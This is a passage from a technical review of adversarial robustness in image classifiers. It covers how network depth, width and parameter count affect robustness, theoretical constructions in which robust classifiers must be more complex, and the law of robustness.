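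Other architecture studies also found benefits from greater depth relative to width. *RobArch* (2023) reports that, with the number of parameters fixed, making a network deeper and narrower improved robustness until catastrophic overfitting set in. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng and colleagues divided the width of each stage by its number of blocks and averaged the results over all stages but the last. The most robust networks had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for a standard ResNet-50.

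Peng's group combined this shape with a new first layer, smooth activation functions and squeeze-and-excitation (which rescales each channel according to the image). With fast one-step training on ImageNet, these changes raised the robust accuracy of a 26-million-parameter ResNet-50 from 30.4% to 39.7% under PGD-10 at ε = 4. A standard network with 127 million parameters reached 36.2%. Enlarging the redesigned network to 104 million parameters raised its robust accuracy to 43.8%, so here too size helped after the redesign.

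The redesign helped less for large CIFAR-10 networks trained with plenty of data. With one million synthetic images, it added 3.5 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack at 37 million parameters and 1.3 at 267 million. With 50 million images, it raised the larger network's accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%.

The findings about individual components are less consistent than those about depth. Huang and Lu's group found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation reduced robustness and helped only with an added skip connection. Peng's group found that the ordinary version helped as long as it did not compress the channel information too much.

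### Adding capacity during training

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses training to determine where to add capacity. It starts with an 18-layer residual network whose blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, then repeatedly widens one block by about 15%. The new filters initially contribute nothing to the output, so widening preserves what the network has learned.

To choose the block, the method estimates how many independent directions its outputs vary in on attacked images, and divides this by the block's current internal width. The block with the highest result is using its capacity most heavily and gets the new filters. The group combined this growth with a stabilisation method that smooths the loss around vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the results were:

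| Training | Parameters relative to standard | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 51.70 |
| Guided growth only | 0.75 | 53.28 |
| Stabilisation only | 1.00 | 56.05 |
| Stabilisation and growth in fixed order | 1.00 | 56.52 |
| Stabilisation and guided growth | 0.79 | 56.94 |

All five networks need about the same computation to classify an image. The full method gained 5.2 points with 21% fewer parameters, but stabilisation alone accounts for 4.4 of those points in a network of fixed size. Growth in a fixed order ended with exactly the standard architecture and scored 0.5 points more than stabilisation alone. Ye and Zhou's group took this as evidence that the order in which a network gains capacity affects its robustness. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only half a point under PGD-20 and was not tested with repeated runs or AutoAttack. The 1.6-point gain from guided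 growth alone is better evidence that a standard network has more parameters than it needs in some blocks.

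## Constructed problems in which robustness provably needs a more complex classifier

A small network may fail to become robust because of its training rather than its size, so experiments can't easily show that robust classification requires a more complex function. Several theorists have instead built artificial problems in which they can prove what a robust classifier requires.

The idea goes back to a 2017 drawing by Mądry and colleagues, in which a straight line separates two sets of points but not the squares around them that mark the permitted changes. Keeping every square on the correct side requires a curved boundary.

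Robustness can require a curved boundary even when a straight line separates the original points. Suppose one class has points at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), the other has a single point at (2, 0), and a perturbation can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the points, but a robust classifier must separate the squares of possible perturbations around them. The squares around the two outer points reach down to height 0, while the square around the middle point reaches up to 0.5. Any straight line that passes under both outer squares is at height 0 or lower in the middle, so it can't also pass over the middle square. An arched boundary can do both, because the squares don't overlap.

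### Three explanations for the difficulty

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, asked why existing methods produced classifiers that were accurate, even under random noise, but not robust to attacks. Nakkiran set aside the possibility that no robust classifier exists, since people seem to classify images robustly. The remaining hypotheses are that learning a robust classifier takes more data, that learning one takes more computation, or that the task itself requires a more complex classifier.

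Schmidt's group had already constructed a problem in which robustness takes more data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a stronger result. For any training set size, there are problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but it is impossible to learn one that is both accurate and robust from that many examples.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes an earlier example of a computational limit, based on cryptography. Inputs in one class are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and inputs in the other are a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit reveals the class unless an attacker changes it. Anyone with a secret key to the generator can still tell the classes apart quickly, but a learner without the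 key can't, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard.

Nakkiran's own contribution was a pair of problems in which the robust classifier has to be more complex.

### A hundred thousand weak clues

In the simpler problem, the label and every coordinate of the input are each +1 or −1. Each coordinate independently agrees with the label with probability 0.51. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, which multiply each coordinate by a weight and add the results.

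For an input with 100,000 coordinates and the label +1, each coordinate averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. (The paper's text gives 0.01, which makes no difference to the argument.) The sum of the coordinates has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. Its sign is wrong only when the sum falls more than six standard deviations below its mean, which happens for fewer than one input in a billion. Random noise of up to 1/2 in each coordinate hardly matters, because it mostly cancels out and its total has a standard deviation of only about 91.

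An attacker with ε = 1/2 can lower every coordinate by 1/2, which lowers the sum by 50,000, from about 2,000 to about −48,000.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the weights have a total size of W, the average score is at most 0.02W, while the attack can lower it by 0.5W. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier's error rate under attack exceeds a fixed constant, however many coordinates there are. A rule that uses only one coordinate survives the attack, since a change of 1/2 can't flip its sign, but it is right only 51% of the time. Adding up three coordinates raises clean accuracy to 51.5% but lowers robust accuracy to 13.3%, because under attack the sum keeps the right sign only if all three agree with the label. Nakkiran proved a similar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for all rules that add up a chosen set of coordinates.

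Rounding the coordinates to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes any attack with ε below 1, as in Schmidt's binary problem, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

The robust classifier here is only slightly more complex than the linear one, with one threshold added per coordinate. Nakkiran acknowledged that the example depends on binary inputs, for which rounding always works, so it doesn't show that robustness ever requires a much larger classifier.

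### A fragile feature in front of a hard function

The other problem makes the difference in complexity exponential. Each input consists of a string z of 100 random bits and one extra coordinate. A function g assigns 0 or 1 to every such string, and the label is g(z). The extra coordinate is ε · g(z), with ε = 0.1 for example.

A classifier that reads the extra coordinate is always right on clean inputs. An attacker can set this coordinate to 0 in every input without exceeding the budget, so that it carries no information. Rounding still recovers the bits of z after the attack, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from them.

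How hard that is depends on g. If a coin flip decides g's value for each string, almost certainly no rule is much shorter than the full table of values. That table is a perfectly robust classifier, but it has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Nakkiran proved that with a function this hard, under attack, any classifier that takes less than exponential time does barely better than guessing.

The extra coordinate is easy to spot, and random noise could hide it. Nakkiran's full version fixes both problems by storing the information in the differences between paired coordinates, so that each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each pair in one set stores the label, with a difference of 2ε for one class and 0 for the other. An attacker can close this gap by moving each coordinate in a pair by ε toward the other, but random noise rarely hides the label in every pair. The remaining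 pairs store the bits of z as differences of 0 or 0.5, which are too far apart to confuse when ε is below 1/8.

### From constructed problems to images

These proofs show that robustness can require a far more complex classifier, but they do not show that it does for photographs. Nakkiran thought that a function as hard as g was unlikely to occur in nature, and suggested a more realistic case in which the function is too hard only for neural networks of a certain size.

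Even that version differs from the experimental results. In the constructed problem, a network too small to compute g does no better than chance under attack. But the best CIFAR-10 networks classify about 75% of images correctly at ε = 8, and much smaller ones are only several points behind. Photographs evidently contain many features that survive an attack and that moderate-sized networks can use. Some of the remaining errors could still involve functions that are hard to compute.

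Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a problem has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is too hard, the problem can be used to build basic cryptographic tools. They would be very surprised if image classification could be used this way, so they suggest that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can probably find it. The proof counts a problem as too hard to learn only if a single attack defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn. It also assumes that an efficient robust classifier exists, which is in doubt if robustness needs more complexity, and the same paper constructs problems in which robust classifiers exist but none is efficient.

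Measurements on real images suggest that robust classifiers exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the closest pairs of training images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 8/255. On MNIST, the closest pair differs by 0.737, so an attacker can't make images of two different digits identical even by changing every pixel in both by 0.3. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the classes in SVHN and a reduced ImageNet were also far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

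If whole classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust. Yang's group concluded that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict, and blamed training methods for the poor results in practice. But measuring the distance to a class requires knowing every image that could belong to it, and the proof puts no limit on the size of the network needed to compute this.

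Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that a robust classifier may have to be enormous. Their construction is in effect a high-dimensional version of Mądry's drawing. They place points on a grid in a flat surface, then move each one slightly above or below the surface, depending on its class. The surface separates the classes perfectly on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every point back onto it, and the class can then be determined only from the point's position on the grid.

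With d coordinates and a grid spacing of about 2ε, there are roughly (1/2ε)^(d−1) points, and their classes can follow any pattern. For ε = 0.1 and ten coordinates, that is 5⁹, or nearly two million points. Li's group proved that for some pattern, any network without a number of parameters exponential in d has an error rate under attack above a fixed constant, even though the classes are well separated and a linear classifier is perfect on clean inputs. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the larger space, the required size is exponential in k instead of d. For MNIST, this would be a large reduction if, as one study the group cites suggests, about ten numbers are enough to describe an image.

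Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust accuracy in practice is due more to the limited expressive power of networks than to flaws in training. The theorem only weakly supports this, because it concerns the worst pattern of classes on a grid, and nearby photographs rarely alternate between classes arbitrarily. The 2020 sweep counts against the conjecture, since training on extra images made networks of the same size much more robust. Those networks could therefore represent more robust classifiers than training on CIFAR-10 alone had found.

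### Capacity needed to fit attacked training images

A separate group of theorems covers fitting the attacked training images, which is an easier goal than robustness on new ones. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three suitably placed points in every way but cannot do this for any four points.

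Their theorem concerns sets of n images with d pixel values each, in which every two images are more than 2δ apart in ℓ2 distance. If a family of classifiers can fit every two-class labeling of every such set, and keep its predictions correct under every change of up to δ to an image, its VC dimension must be at least of order n · d. Without an attack, a four-layer network with a VC dimension of order n · log n is enough to fit the labels.

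Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, sketch where the factor d comes from. Each image has a ball of permitted changes around it, all of which must receive the same label. Take two images with opposite labels whose balls almost touch. Depending on where the pair is placed, the two balls can divide d fixed points in any of the 2^d possible ways. A family of classifiers that can fit every such pair can therefore label those d points in every way. Using n/2 pairs gives about nd/2 such points.

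The number of parameters this requires depends on depth. At a fixed depth, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so robust fitting takes about d times as many as ordinary fitting. For MNIST, that is about n · d parameters, or 47 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ye's smallest pruned MNIST network was robust with about 13,500, so real digits are evidently much easier to fit than the worst case. If depth is unlimited, the theorem implies only that about √(nd) parameters are necessary, or about 6,900 for MNIST. This doesn't rule out even the smallest network in the 2017 series.

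Kim and his co-authors also showed how much the requirement depends on the distance between classes. They define a robustness ratio, ρ, as the attack budget divided by half the smallest distance between images of different classes. At ρ = 1, the balls of allowed perturbations around the closest two such images touch. The √(nd) bound applies once ρ exceeds √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Based on Yang's measurements, ρ is about 0.30 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, although these measurements use the largest pixel change instead of ℓ2 distance. At that ratio, the part of the lower bound that comes from the VC dimension is only about 5% higher than for ordinary fitting.

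Kim and colleagues found another requirement that matters more at moderate ratios. For some datasets, the first hidden layer needs at least about ρ²d units, or roughly 270 at the CIFAR-10 ratio. Even Mądry's simple CIFAR-10 network has over 16,000, because it applies 16 filters at each of 1,024 positions. The group also proved that robustness requires no extra parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, when ρ is below 1/(5n√d). For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, far too small to be useful. Between these extremes, the number of parameters known to be necessary is still lower than the number known to be enough.

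Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training can reach a low loss on attacked training images if the network is wide enough. The width must be at least of order d², about 600,000 units for MNIST. The guarantee gets worse with depth, the opposite of what experiments have found. They acknowledged that extra capacity seems to help much less with new images than with the training loss, as in Mądry's CIFAR-10 comparison.

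### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, replaced attacks with smoothness. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, L, taken over all inputs and not just near one image. For a function with p parameters that fits n training examples with d values each, they proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (a/σ) · √(nd/p)

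Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and a is how far the function's average squared error on the training data falls below σ². Fitting the noise while keeping L small therefore takes about n · d parameters, whereas about n are enough if L can be large.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function has almost the same value at nearly every input. The chance that one such function, chosen in advance, matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

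The bound is close to the best possible, because a function that memorises all n examples can keep L small with only n(d + 1) numbers. Training a large network and then compressing it doesn't avoid the requirement. If most of the network's weights are set to zero, the bound still holds with p replaced by the number of remaining weights, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry's MNIST networks in a discussion they called highly speculative. Since digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels allow, they assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150. Multiplying this by the 60,000 training images gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry's 2017 experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to 3 million. The prediction is closer to these results than the 60,000 parameters given by the classical rule of one per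 example.

Ye's pruning results suggest that the jump came mostly from small networks failing to train, which weakens this comparison but doesn't contradict the law. With an effective dimension of 15 and 13,500 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 8, which implies only that the function can't be perfectly smooth.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. The usual training set has 1.28 million images, and their paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Using those figures instead gives roughly 50 million parameters, fewer than many existing networks have. The law can't predict the size of a robust ImageNet model while the effective dimension is this uncertain.

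Another difference is that the law links training error to worst-case smoothness, while the experiments measure robust accuracy on test images. The law also uses ℓ2 distance instead of a limit on each pixel, and its main form uses squared error. Most importantly, it applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that stopping training early could avoid the law's requirement, and that the robust overfitting experiments by Rice's group fit this view.

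Later papers have changed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n, without the factor d, may be enough. *Does Order Matter* lists an extension to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, dependent training examples, and a wider range of input distributions, but still requires a fit below the noise level.

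### Simpler tasks and simpler models

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) use "simple" to mean having fewer output classes, not fewer parameters, so the title does not contradict the results above. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with between 2 and 10 labels, merging the remaining classes into one, and tested them all on telling one class from the rest. Networks with fewer labels were more robust, especially those with two or four. After ordinary training, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

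The group then trained ten networks, each to recognise one class, and predicted the class whose network gave the highest score. At ε = 8, this combination was 44.4% accurate under PGD-20, compared with 43.2% for a single 18-layer network. The gain was 3.3 points with a small convolutional network and 0.8 points with a 50-layer network.

The combination has about ten times as many parameters as the single network, so its small advantage is not evidence against a need for capacity. Part of the gain may also come from a weaker attack, since Qian and colleagues found that the ten networks' gradients point in different directions, which makes it harder for gradient-based attacks to fool them together. If anything, the experiment with fewer labels fits the capacity hypothesis, because a network of fixed size was more robust when its task was easier.

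In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a simple model becoming robust. They analysed a small transformer on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern for the image's class, and the others contain only noise. The transformer's attention layer can learn to give the informative patch more weight. With a moderate attack budget, however, the attack cancels this learning, so all patches keep nearly equal weights and the model becomes linear.

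The linear model can still be robust. If the class pattern is strong enough compared with the noise, adversarial training brings the loss on attacked training images close to zero and the error on attacked test images is very small. In this problem, adversarial training leads to a simpler function than ordinary training, the reverse of Nakkiran's examples, so the complexity a robust classifier needs depends on the data.

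The proof still requires a very large model, because the number of values in each patch must grow faster than the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, that means more than 2.5 billion values per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Zhang and colleagues use this condition to guarantee that training succeeds, but they don't prove that a smaller model would fail.
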